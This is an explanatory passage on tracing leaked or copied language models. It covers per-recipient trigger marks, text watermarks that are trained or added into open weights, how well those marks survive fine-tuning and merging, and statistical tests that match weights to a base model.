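If every copy has the same mark, a match shows which model a suspect model came from but not who passed it on. To find that out, the developer must give each recipient a differently marked copy. Film studios have done this for years. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes how Hollywood traces leaked films to the particular copy it distributed, and how marks in cinemas reveal where someone made an illegal recording.

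Uchida and colleagues had already suggested individual marks for neural networks, and Guo and colleagues give every user a separate key. Individual marks can identify the first recipient of the weights, which no other kind of mark can do.

Recipients can weaken this kind of marking by comparing their copies. If the copies differ only in their marks, any difference shows where a mark is. Guo and colleagues therefore add random noise elsewhere in the embedding table to make the real positions harder to find. They simulated groups of up to eight recipients who pooled their copies. Detection became harder as the group grew, though with some settings the researchers could still identify all eight recipients.

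Nasery and colleagues let the marks overlap instead. They make one long list of triggers and randomly choose which ones to insert in each copy. Their simulation had 2,048 recipients, and each trigger had a 24.3% chance of going into any given copy. With a list of 2,048 triggers, a copy contains about 498 of them and shares about 121 with any other copy. If one recipient leaks its copy, the developer finds about 498 matches for that recipient and about 121 for each of the others.

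Three recipients who work together still have about 29 triggers in common, which they can't find by comparing their copies because all three give the same answer. All 29 count against each of the three, but only about seven count against an innocent recipient. With lists of this length or longer, the developer almost always identified at least one member of the group.

Larger groups are much harder to catch. The number of triggers that guarantees catching a group of K recipients grows in proportion to 2^K × K^(K+1), so it is about 25 times as large for four recipients as for three. Nasery and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice, because a group of four would have to run four models for every answer.

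Russinovich and colleagues propose that every pair of copies share at least two triggers. This takes at least N(N − 1) triggers for N recipients, which is 90 for ten recipients but 9,900 for a hundred. Their method therefore suits a developer with a few early customers.

Mistral was in roughly this position in early 2024, when the language model miqu-1-70b appeared on Hugging Face. The Decoder reported that the model had leaked on the message board 4chan and that it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most of the tests users ran. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, according to VentureBeat. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post on 31 January, reproduced by TechBriefly (2024). He described the file as a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, which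 Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

Liu and colleagues use the leak to illustrate why developers need marks, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Mensch did not say what kind of watermark it was or whether each customer had a different one. If each customer had a different mark, Mistral could have worked out from the file which customer it came from, but would still have needed that customer's records or a confession to identify the employee. If all the copies had the same mark, Mistral could only have confirmed that the model was its own, and must have found out about the employee in some other way.

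In open-weight models, an inserted mark can help show where a model came from but not who took it. A public download can't have personal marks, because everyone receives the same file. A developer could in principle generate a differently marked copy for each person who fills in an access form, and with Guo and colleagues' scheme this would take fairly little compute because it needs no training. But anyone could register under two names and compare the two copies to look for the marks. A licence like Llama 2's also lets recipients pass their copies on, so a personal mark would soon point to someone who had shared the model legally.

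### Forged claims and advance commitments

A company's word that it inserted a trigger is not proof. Someone could prompt a competitor's model, write down ten odd answers and present them as triggers inserted before release. Marks read from the weights can be faked too, because a claimant who already has the weights can make up a secret matrix that produces any 256 bits. The 1 in 2^256 odds of a chance match apply only if the matrix existed before the claimant had the weights.

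Chain & Hash makes forgery harder because a claimant can choose the questions but not the answers. Russinovich and colleagues calculate that a forger has at most a 1 in 256^10 chance of guessing all ten answers, but their test requires only two matches. At the rate of chance matches they measured, a forger would need to try about 22,000 lists of questions on average to find one that passes, which is not much work for a computer. The low threshold suits a developer looking for copies of its own model. A court should ask for more matches, or for proof that the list is older than the release.

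The developer can provide this proof by committing to its triggers in advance. It puts the questions, the answers and a long random number into a file, computes the file's hash and publishes the hash somewhere that reliably records the date before it releases the weights. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, and the random number prevents anyone from confirming a guess about them. The developer can't change the file afterward without changing the hash. In a dispute, it hands over the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and try the triggers. A forger would have had to choose working triggers before seeing the model.

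Opening the file uses up all the triggers in it, so it makes sense to publish a separate hash for each small batch. If Nasery and colleagues' 24,576 triggers were split into batches of 100, they would last about 245 disputes. A developer could also deposit its list with a trusted third party, which *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* says may be necessary to rule out false claims.

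A commitment proves when someone chose the triggers but not who trained the model. A company could take another developer's model, commit to ten triggers of its own, train them in and claim the result as entirely its own work. Russinovich and colleagues would settle such ownership disputes by testing the earliest public version. If the original developer had marked its release, the developer's triggers should appear in both models, while the company's should appear only in the later one. Guo and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which the real owner is the party that can produce both the unmarked original and a copy with only one mark.

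Both tests work only if the original developer marked the model before release. The developer can't add a mark to copies already on other people's machines, though it can still mark its next version.

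## Watermarks that show up in the text a released model writes

Triggers can't help the applicant in the invented example, who has only a rejection letter. To trace the letter to a model, an examiner needs something recognisable in its wording. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds for this purpose. Readers don't notice it, but a detector with the secret key can find it.

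Providers of closed models add the pattern while the model is writing. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and separate software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The provider alters this draw to favour certain tokens. Google uses such a watermark, SynthID, on a large scale.

A watermark applied when tokens are drawn is useless for an open-weight model. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who run a model themselves control the drawing step and can draw tokens straight from the model's own probabilities. They may avoid the watermark unintentionally, since ordinary software for running models doesn't include the developer's altered step. The pattern therefore has to be in the weights, so that the model's own probabilities favour the watermark's tokens.

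### Counting green tokens

Most of this work builds on a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before each new token, a function uses the secret key and one or more preceding tokens to split the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key. The green list contains a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, often a quarter. The scheme adds a fixed amount δ to the raw score of every green token before the model converts the scores into probabilities. The lists change with the preceding tokens, so the scheme doesn't favour the same words everywhere.

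Adding δ to a raw score multiplies the token's weight relative to the red tokens by e^δ, which is about 7.4 if δ is 2. If the green tokens together had a 25% chance of coming next, they now have

(0.25 × 7.4) / (0.25 × 7.4 + 0.75) ≈ 71%

But if the model gives a red token a 99.9% chance, such as the last word of a set phrase, the green tokens' chance only rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. The pattern therefore builds up where several words are plausible. Computer code is hard to mark because it offers little choice.

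To test a text, the detector uses the key to work out the lists again and counts the green tokens. If g of the T tokens are green, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count under chance. In a letter of 200 tokens (about 150 words) with γ = 0.25, chance would produce about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the letter has 80, z is about 4.9. An unmarked letter would score that high about once in two million.

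If fine-tuning has weakened the mark and the letter has only 60 green tokens, z is about 1.6. About one unmarked letter in twenty scores that high, so the count is no longer evidence that the marked model wrote the letter, though it may have.

Longer texts make the watermark easier to detect. If 30% of the tokens in a 1,000-token text are green, z is about 3.7, and a score that high would occur by chance in only about one in 7,600 texts.

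### Training a model to favour green tokens

One way to get the pattern into the weights is distillation, which Gu and colleagues applied to watermarks in 2024. The developer makes two copies of the model. One, the teacher, runs with the green-list boost switched on. The other, the student, runs without it and learns to give the same probabilities as the teacher. At each position in a training text, the loss is

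loss = Σ teacher(v) × log(teacher(v) / student(v))

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. The loss is zero only if the two copies agree completely. In a simpler version, the student just trains on texts the teacher has written. Either way, the developer releases the student, which writes green-heavy text with ordinary software, and tests for the mark with the original key.

The student has to learn a rule designed to look random, and it learns it imperfectly. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one. The figure was 99% for one teacher based on Llama 3 8B and 84% for its student. When the lists depended on two preceding tokens, the figure for a student was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

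OpenMarkX is a platform for embedding and testing watermarks, and its main method, OpenMark, adapts the watermarking rule to the student. A small network reads the ten preceding words and gives every token in the vocabulary a value between −1 and 1, which raises or lowers the teacher's raw score for that token in proportion. Xue and colleagues train this network together with the student, so the rule shifts towards patterns the student can learn. A rule with no pattern would be the easiest to learn, so extra terms in the loss keep the values away from zero and balance the positive and negative ones.

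To test a text, the developer averages the network's values for the text's tokens. On Llama 3 8B, this test caught 92% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, while two distilled green-list schemes caught 83% and 84%. OpenMark's text also scored better than theirs on perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily. Xue and colleagues measured 3.6 for the unmarked model, 4.2 for OpenMark, and 4.9 and 6.2 for the other two schemes.

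OpenMark also trains the student to help the watermark survive later fine-tuning. Ordinary text contains many red tokens, and training on it teaches the model to use them again. Xue and colleagues therefore generate text with the watermark reversed, compute the direction in which training on that text would move the weights, and train the student so that a small step in that direction weakens the watermark only slightly.

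### Adding noise to chosen weights

A developer can also change the weights directly. In *GaussMark* (2025), Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin select part of a model, such as one table of weights in one layer, and add a small random number to each weight in it. These random numbers, ξ, are the secret key. Adding them takes no training and doesn't slow the model down.

The noise makes some texts slightly more likely than before and others slightly less. A text by the marked model will on average be one of those it made more likely, and the detector checks for this by calculating

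ψ = (ξ · ∇log p(y)) / (σ‖∇log p(y)‖)

Here p(y) is the probability the original, unmarked model assigns to the text y. The gradient, ∇log p(y), has one number for each selected weight, measuring how much more likely the text would become if that weight increased slightly. The detector multiplies each number by the noise added to that weight and adds up the results. It then divides by the size of the noise (σ) and the length of the gradient, so that scores for different texts are comparable.

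If a text is independent of the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, whoever wrote it. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false positive rate of 1% for news reports, official letters and the output of other models.

Stronger noise is easier to detect but does more damage to the writing, and *GaussMark* itself calls for further work on text quality before anyone uses the method in practice. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, reduce the damage with further training. They start with weak noise and have the model write texts. It earns a higher reward for texts with a high ψ, minus a penalty:

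objective = average ψ − λ × penalty

The penalty measures how badly the model predicts human writing, and λ sets how much it counts. Reinforcement learning usually penalises a model for differing from its original version, but strengthening a watermark requires the model to differ. When Zhao and colleagues tried the usual penalty, detection was hardly better than GaussMark's at similar text quality (79.6% compared with 78.8%).

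With the penalty based on human writing, MarkTune detected 96.4% of 200-token texts by a Qwen model with four billion weights, at a 1% false positive rate. Perplexity was 5.04, compared with 5.16 for GaussMark and 4.92 for the unmarked model. Training took about eight hours on four data-centre processors. Detection fell to 74% for texts of 100 tokens and 41% for texts of 50, and a one-paragraph rejection letter could easily be that short.

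### Changing the last layer

The last layer of a language model is a table of weights, U, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies this table by h, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, to get the raw score of every token. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, release the model with U + ΔW in place of U, where

ΔW = G × S × P

The multiplication starts with P, which rearranges h so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Bakshi and colleagues train P on 1.5 million pairs, each containing the model's numbers for a passage and those from a separate model built to compare meanings. S then uses the result to select from 254 fixed green lists, though in practice it usually blends several. G contains the lists and raises the scores of the tokens on them.

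The choice of list depends on meaning instead of the exact preceding token, so the mark should survive rewording. After another language model paraphrased the texts, the detector caught 91% of those from Llama 2 and 79% of those from a Mistral model, at a 1% false positive rate. Without P, it caught 76% and 73%.

The detector doesn't count green tokens. It compares how likely each token in the text is under the marked and the original model:

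score = (1/T) × Σ log(p_marked / p_original)

If the marked model found each token 10% more likely than the original did, the score would be log 1.1, or about 0.095. This score uses more information than a count of green tokens. In one comparison at a 0.1% false positive rate, Bakshi and colleagues detected every text with the score, but only 51% by counting.

However, the score has no universal p-value, because the typical score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. (A green-token count has a known average for unmarked text of any origin.) The developer therefore has to set the threshold using a sample of unmarked texts. If the sample consists of news articles, the false positive rate for letters from an immigration office could be higher or lower than the rate measured on the sample.

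OpenStamp also can't protect a model whose original weights are already public. Anyone with both versions can subtract one version's last layer from the other's to get ΔW, or just use the original. Bakshi and colleagues have published marked versions of four popular open models, but while the originals remain available, these only demonstrate the method. Removing the mark is harder without the original. When the team replaced the last layer of Llama 2 with random numbers and retrained it on 800 million tokens, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model.

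### How well the marks survive changes to the model

Gloaguen and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested the methods available in early 2025. They watermarked Llama 2 7B, altered it in the ways users commonly do, and had each altered version write 100 texts of 200 tokens. Besides GaussMark and the distilled green list, they tested KTH, which steers the random draw of tokens instead of changing their scores, and Unremovable, which adds a fixed random bonus to each token's score in the last layer. Unremovable is easy to remove from most current models because they normally have no such bonuses, so anyone can see the added ones and delete them.

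The table shows the share of texts the detectors flagged at a 5% false positive rate. A detector that could no longer pick up the watermark at all would still flag about 5%.

| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | Distilled KTH | Unremovable | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 77–78% | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 76–89% | not tested | 91–97% |
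| Merging halfway with the unmarked original | 50% | 15% | 93% | 68% |
| Merging 70% of the way to the original | 17% | 11% | 83% | 33% |
| Low-rank adapter, web text, 500 steps | 76% | 14% | 94% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning, web text, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 24% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning, web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 23% | 29% |
| Low-rank adapter, mathematics, 2,500 steps | 99% | 47% | 95% | 96% |
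| Full fine-tuning, mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 51% | 66% |

With only 100 texts per test, a figure near 50% could be off by ten points either way, but the overall pattern is clear. The watermark mostly survives quantization and pruning because they are designed to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. No method survived both merging and fine-tuning, which do change behaviour. The team also tried a version of the distilled green list that avoids the weights most involved in losing the mark. It did slightly better after merging, but after 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text it was back at 22%.

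Five hundred steps is not much training. In the similar set-up that Bakshi and colleagues use, it amounts to about 12 million tokens.

The detection figures for models fine-tuned on mathematics look better partly because the tests used continuations of news articles. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the same models on mathematical text, detection was much lower. Watermarks fade fastest in the subject that the fine-tuning covers. This is a problem for the applicant, because the firm in the example fine-tuned its model on old case files, and the applicant would want to test letters about cases.

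Training a watermark into a model on more text helps it survive later fine-tuning somewhat better. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green list into GPT-2, a small older model, using about nine billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, detection was 91%, compared with 66% for the usual training. After fine-tuning on web text, the figures were 84% and 73%. Training on that scale would be expensive for a large model, and the GPT-2 results may not carry over to one.

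### What newer methods have improved

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, deal with merging by rehearsing it during training. At each step, they make a temporary blend of the marked model θ and the original θ₀:

θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

They choose α at random, measure how well the blend reproduces the watermark, and use the result to correct θ. With one common merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points, and by up to 51, compared with ordinary distillation.

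In practice, people usually merge models that descend from the same release, so both parents have the watermark. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned a marked Llama model separately on German and on mathematics, then merged the two. With their method, the merged model's watermark was easier to detect than either parent's. A merge can therefore restore some of the watermark that fine-tuning has erased, but fine-tuning still erases a lot of it, as the first rows of the next table show.

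| Method | Change to the marked model | False positive rate | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharff and colleagues | Fine-tuning, tested on the same subject | 1% | about 98% | about 15–25% |
| Scharff and colleagues | Fine-tuning, tested on other subjects | 1% | about 98% | about 28–40% |
| OpenMark | Fine-tuning on mathematics, 300 steps | 5% | 99% | 70% |
| OpenMark | Fine-tuning on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 5% | 99% | 37% |
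| OpenMark | Fine-tuning on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 1% | 92% | 17% |
| MarkTune | Low-rank adapter, web text, 1,500 steps | 1% | 96% | 73% |
| OpenStamp, Llama 2 | Instruction tuning, tested on news text | 1% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| OpenStamp, Llama 2 | Instruction tuning, tested on answers to instructions | 1% | not given | 70% |
| OpenStamp, Mistral | Instruction tuning, tested on answers to instructions | 1% | not given | 45% |

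OpenMark's 37% is better than the 23% for the best older scheme in the same test, but it isn't much use for judging a single letter. Suppose an examiner tests 1,000 letters, of which 100 come from the fine-tuned model. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector flags 37 of those 100 and about 45 of the other 900, so most of the flags are false alarms. At a 1% rate, it flags 17 and about nine. About two thirds of the flags are then correct, but the examiner misses 83 of the 100 letters from the model.

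OpenStamp's results depend heavily on the kind of text. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned the marked models on instructions paired with answers, as developers do to turn a model into an assistant. News text kept its mark completely, but answers to instructions, which are what an assistant writes, lost much of theirs. On Llama 2's answers, the distilled green list fell to 9%, while Unremovable matched OpenStamp at 71%, but only because nobody deleted it. In a separate test, Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on web text to erase the marks. All the marks faded, though OpenStamp's lasted longest.

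The table's results can't be used to rank the methods, because the teams used different models, training data and watermark strengths. Results for a single method also vary widely, even with the same model, kind of prompt and false positive rate. Zhao and colleagues caught 58% of news texts written by Llama 2 7B with a distilled green list, while Bakshi and colleagues caught 99%. MarkTune's 73% is the most encouraging result for fine-tuning, but it comes from a test with a low-rank adapter, which weakened the watermark much less than full fine-tuning did in the ETH Zurich test. Zhao and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning of the finished model.

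### A watermark in French only

Even a weak pattern can be good evidence if there is enough text, so an owner can use a text watermark to prove ownership of the model behind a service that answers prompts. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, the ETH Zurich group trains a model to use a green list only when it writes in French. A second term in the loss keeps its writing in other languages unchanged. To check a service, the owner asks it many questions in French, joins the answers together and calculates a single z-score.

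French questions look more natural than most triggers, so an operator is less likely to notice and block them. With 1,000 questions, the group detected the mark every time in 25 ordinary situations (including quantization, pruning and fine-tuning) and under five targeted attacks.

More text helps because the green-list formula can then detect a smaller excess of green tokens. Unmarked text reaches a z of 4 about three times in 100,000. To reach that score, a 200-token letter needs 75 green tokens, or 37.5%, where chance alone would give 25%. If 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each were tested together and had no repeated phrases, 25.4% would be enough.

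In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) repeated the Llama 3.1 8B experiment and found that the model wrote much worse French. Its accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64 to 61%, much as the ETH Zurich group had reported. But when it wrote stories in French, perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and an AI judge's average score fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10. They also found that the figure originally reported as perplexity was actually the model's average uncertainty about its next token. A company with French-speaking customers would probably not release a model that writes French this badly.

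Weakening the boost from δ = 4 to δ = 2 still left perplexity at more than twice the unmarked model's, and at δ = 1 the mark was no longer reliably detectable. Hwang and colleagues instead boost only green tokens whose raw score is close to the highest. If "big" and "large" have nearly equal scores, boosting "large" does no harm, but boosting a word the model would hardly ever produce can spoil the sentence. The detector counts only the positions where the top two tokens were nearly tied.

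To test whether the choice of tokens mattered, and not just their number, the team compared this rule with boosting random green tokens that had the same total probability. In one pair of models, perplexity was 4% higher than the unmarked model's with near-ties and 25% higher with random tokens. Both versions started from δ = 4, the value that had earlier ruined the French text.

Near-tie marks are too sparse to detect in single texts. With 256 tokens, the two sparsest versions stayed below the detection threshold, and they passed it only as more answers accumulated. The method suits a developer investigating a chat service, who can collect many answers, but is little help to someone with only one letter to examine. An operator could also defeat the test by refusing to answer in French.

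### From a detected text to a person

Even if the mark survives in the agency's model, a clerk may edit the letter before sending it. With MarkTune, deleting a fifth of the words at random reduced detection from 96% to 48%, and deleting half reduced it to 7%. Translation into French and back left it at 86%, and light paraphrasing at 85%, but heavy paraphrasing cut it to 25%. Failing to find the watermark is therefore weak evidence that the letter came from somewhere else.

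A watermark found in a text can identify the model that wrote it quite reliably. Xue and colleagues watermarked three models separately and ran each detector on texts from all three. The detectors flagged 91 to 92% of the texts from their own model and at most 1.3% of those from the others. But as with other marks in a public download, a match doesn't identify a person. Text with a Llama watermark could equally have come from the firm's product, a competitor's product or a private laptop.

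Giving each customer a different key could help narrow down whose copy of the model wrote a text, as it can with other inserted marks. Zhao and colleagues tested a marked model's texts with ten wrong keys, and each key produced a match between 0.8 and 1.4% of the time, close to the 1% expected by chance.

A match doesn't show that the developer approved of the text, either. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can make the model write harmful text with a genuine watermark, and so has little need to forge one.

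The applicant can't run any of these tests without the developer's help. Counting green tokens requires the secret key, and GaussMark, MarkTune and OpenStamp also require the original unmarked model. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that developers offer detection as an online service, so that outsiders can submit a text without seeing the key. The applicant would still have to guess which developer to ask, or send the letter to each one.

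## Recognising an altered copy from its weights

A court-appointed expert who receives the weights of the agency's product has an easier task than an applicant with a letter, because the expert can compare those weights with the weights of Llama or another published model. The expert looks for a fingerprint the product inherited from its base model. The base model's developer doesn't need to have inserted a mark or kept a key, so the method also works on models released years ago.

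### Why unrelated models have unrelated weights

Training begins with random numbers, and two developers who start separately draw different ones. A common way to compare two tables of weights, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, and the denominator adjusts for the overall magnitude of the numbers in each table. Identical tables score 1. Two unrelated tables of 16.8 million random numbers typically score within about 0.0002 of zero. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. If the changes are random and a tenth as large as the weights, the score is still 0.995.

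Long training changes the weights more, but some of the starting point survives. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) give a reason in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. Many rearrangements of a network leave its answers, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so training doesn't push the weights in those directions. The original random arrangement stays roughly in place as a result. This argument is exact only for idealised training, and the widely used AdamW method departs from that somewhat. Even so, they found strong matches after trillions more tokens of training.

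They also trained four small models, using two random starting points and two datasets. Models matched only if they shared a starting point, and they did so even when their training data differed. This kind of test therefore detects a shared starting point. It can't detect distillation into a separately initialised model, and it could falsely indicate copying if two developers used the same code and the same random seed (the number that determines the random starting point).

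### Reordered and rescaled copies

Reordering or rescaling units, which can hide a mark read from fixed positions, also defeats a position-by-position comparison of weights. Suppose a layer has two hidden units. The first reads its input with a weight of 3 and passes the result on with a weight of 2, and the second uses weights of 5 and 1. Ignoring the steps in between, their combined effect is

3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11

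If someone swaps the units, the reading weights change from (3, 5) to (5, 3), but the sum is still 11. Doubling the first unit's reading weight and halving its other weight doesn't change the sum either.

The solution, as in the watermark by Guo and colleagues, is to use products like these instead of the weights. HuRef, published by Zeng and colleagues in 2024, was an early method of this kind for language models. It multiplies tables from the attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer to get quantities that don't depend on the order of the units, then measures their cosine similarity. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, HuRef also turns these quantities into a picture that people can compare by eye, with a cryptographic proof that the picture comes from the owner's weights. The owner can publish the picture without revealing the model.

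*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested both approaches on shuffled copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Direct comparison clearly deteriorated, especially when the shuffling affected the main channels that run through the whole network, while HuRef's products stayed stable.

Comparing products of weight matrices doesn't detect every disguised copy, however. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) constructs other changes that preserve a model's answers but evade HuRef. A similarity score also doesn't come with a threshold for deciding that one model was copied from another. An expert who reports a score of 0.8 to a court should be able to say how often unrelated models score that high.

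### Turning similarity into a probability

Zhu and colleagues answer this with a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights are independent, which holds if the models' starting weights were drawn separately at random. The p-value is the probability of a match at least as close as the observed one if the weights are independent.

The test gets this probability from the same shuffling that prevents direct comparison. The order of the hidden units is random at the start of training, and standard training methods treat all units alike. Training is therefore just as likely to produce a shuffled copy of a model as the model itself. The examiner makes 99 shuffled copies of the known model, then ranks the original and the copies by how close each is to the suspect. If the known model and the suspect are unrelated, the original is equally likely to take any of the 100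 places. It would come first one time in a hundred, so first place gives a p-value of 0.01.

Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take a huge number of copies. A faster version pairs each unit in a layer of the known model with a unit in the suspect, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity. In a derivative, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on. In an unrelated model, the pairing is random. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order:

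r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is how far each unit's partner is from the expected position. Suppose a layer has ten units, and all pair up correctly except two neighbours that have swapped places. Then Σd² is 2 and r is 0.988. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and only ten of these are at least this close to the original order, so the p-value is about 1 in 363,000. For real layers with thousands of units, Zhu and colleagues calculate the p-value from r with a standard approximation.

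They then combine the layers' p-values using Fisher's method, which sums their logarithms. Weak evidence therefore adds up if it appears throughout the network. If each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 1 in 60 million.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 public models with the same design as Llama 7B (210 pairs). All 69 related pairs had p-values close to zero. Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, were one of several pairs with p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number the software could handle. Llama 2 and the independently trained Amber had p-values of 0.36 and 0.88 in two versions of the test.

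The models' answers were a much poorer guide. Code Llama derives from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than Amber's did.

The test also confirmed part of what Mistral's chief executive said about the leaked model miqu-1-70b. Its weights matched those of Llama 2 70B with a p-value below the same limit, while two unrelated models of that size had p-values above 0.5.

With probabilities this small, an examiner can search a whole platform. If they compared one base model with 1.88 million unrelated models and accepted only p-values below one in a billion, the expected number of false matches would be about 0.002. This guarantee depends on how the known model was trained, but not on anything the suspect model's owner did, so a developer who knows its own training process can trust a match without trusting that owner.

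### When the owner hides the match

The owner can still prevent a match by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. To address this, Zhu and colleagues use the structure of the feed-forward layers in most current models. Each unit in these layers has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and the layer multiplies their results together. Anyone who moves a unit's gate weights must apparently move its up weights too, or the model's answers will change.

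The examiner runs the same texts through both models and pairs their units twice, once by their gate values and once by their up values. If one model derives from the other, the two pairings should agree, even if someone has shuffled the units. If the models are unrelated, the pairings should agree only by chance.

Zhu and colleagues can't prove an exact error rate for this version. But on the 141 unrelated pairs, its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. On all the related pairs, they were practically zero. The test also still recognised the feed-forward layers of Vicuna, a derivative of Llama 2, after the team replaced each one with a layer twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original.

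It can also trace parts of a model. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues worked out which of the larger model's 32 blocks supplied the smaller model's 28 blocks. In the first block, Meta apparently kept 8,192 of the 14,336 hidden units, from all over the layer.

Zhang and Goldstein's method handles another obstacle, a change of tokenizer (the list of tokens into which a model divides text). It takes the tokens that both models share and finds the rotation that best lines up their embedding tables. If the models are related, this rotation should be close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering of the table's columns. The closeness, c, can be at most n, the number of columns, and the p-value is approximately

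p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for the number of possible reorderings. For a table with 896 columns, c must exceed about 102 to count as any evidence.

To test this, they deleted the embedding table of a small Qwen model with 896 columns and trained a new one for a different tokenizer. After 1.64 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5 and the relationship was undetectable. After 3.28 billion tokens, c was 179.6, which gives a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. The new table had to line up with the inherited layers again as it became useful to them.

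Adding noise to the embeddings didn't hide the match either. When the noise was as large as the weights, the two models tested scored little better than guessing on a knowledge exam, but c was still above 99% of its maximum. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method might miss some combinations of disguises.

They also compared five methods on LeaFBench, which *Reading Between the Lines* describes as a collection of 149 variants of seven base models. At a 1% false positive rate, their own method caught every related pair, HuRef caught 94%, and REEF, which compares the values inside two running models, caught 63%. LeaFBench contains no pruned or enlarged models, so these figures are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on those harder cases.

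### Three fingerprints from 2026

Researchers have also looked for fingerprints small enough to store in a register and compare quickly. The smallest consists of eight numbers. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (October 2026), He, Chen and colleagues measured how evenly each layer's gate table spreads its effect over different directions, then averaged the results within eight groups of layers, from first to last. They compared two models by the squared correlation between their eight averages.

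In a test with 30 related and 90 unrelated pairs, a threshold of 0.9 caught 90% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the unrelated pairs. An expert who compared the agency's product with a hundred unrelated base models would get about four false matches. If the eight numbers were random, unrelated pairs would pass the threshold about once in 3,000 comparisons. The real rate is much higher, probably because the values rise and fall at similar depths in many models.

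Random noise barely changes the fingerprint, but He and colleagues weakened it by deliberately changing the strongest directions. One such change lowered the score of a true match to 0.89, just below the threshold, and made the model only 3% worse at predicting text. They haven't properly tested merged models or models without gate tables.

*FNF*, by Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), is especially suited to enlarged models and uses a technique from brain imaging. The examiner runs ten texts through each model and uses a statistical procedure to find 64 groups of neurons that tend to be active together. The score is the highest correlation between the activity of any group in one model and any group in the other on those texts.

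The main test was Solar-10.7B, which its developer made from Mistral-7B by going from 32 layers to 48. REEF gave this pair a score of only 0.32. The next table gives some of FNF's scores.

| Models | Relationship | FNF score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat and Code Llama | Same base model | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 7B chat and Vicuna 1.5 | Same base model | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | Enlarged copy | 0.57 |
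| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 3B | Same developer, different size | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 7B chat and a copy with half its weights pruned | Pruned copy | 0.50–0.95, depending on the method |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B | Unrelated | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 7B chat and Amber | Unrelated | 0.30 |

The related pairs score higher than the unrelated ones, but the gap is narrow, and Liu and colleagues give no error rates. The two Qwen models score almost as high as Mistral and its enlarged copy. FNF scores may therefore reflect similar data and training methods as well as inherited weights, which would make them risky to use as proof of copying.

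Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, fingerprint a model by how it internally separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They run about 5,000 prompts of each kind through the model, average its internal values for each set, and subtract one average from the other. They then compare the resulting direction between models by cosine similarity. Independently trained models scored within about 0.03 of zero.

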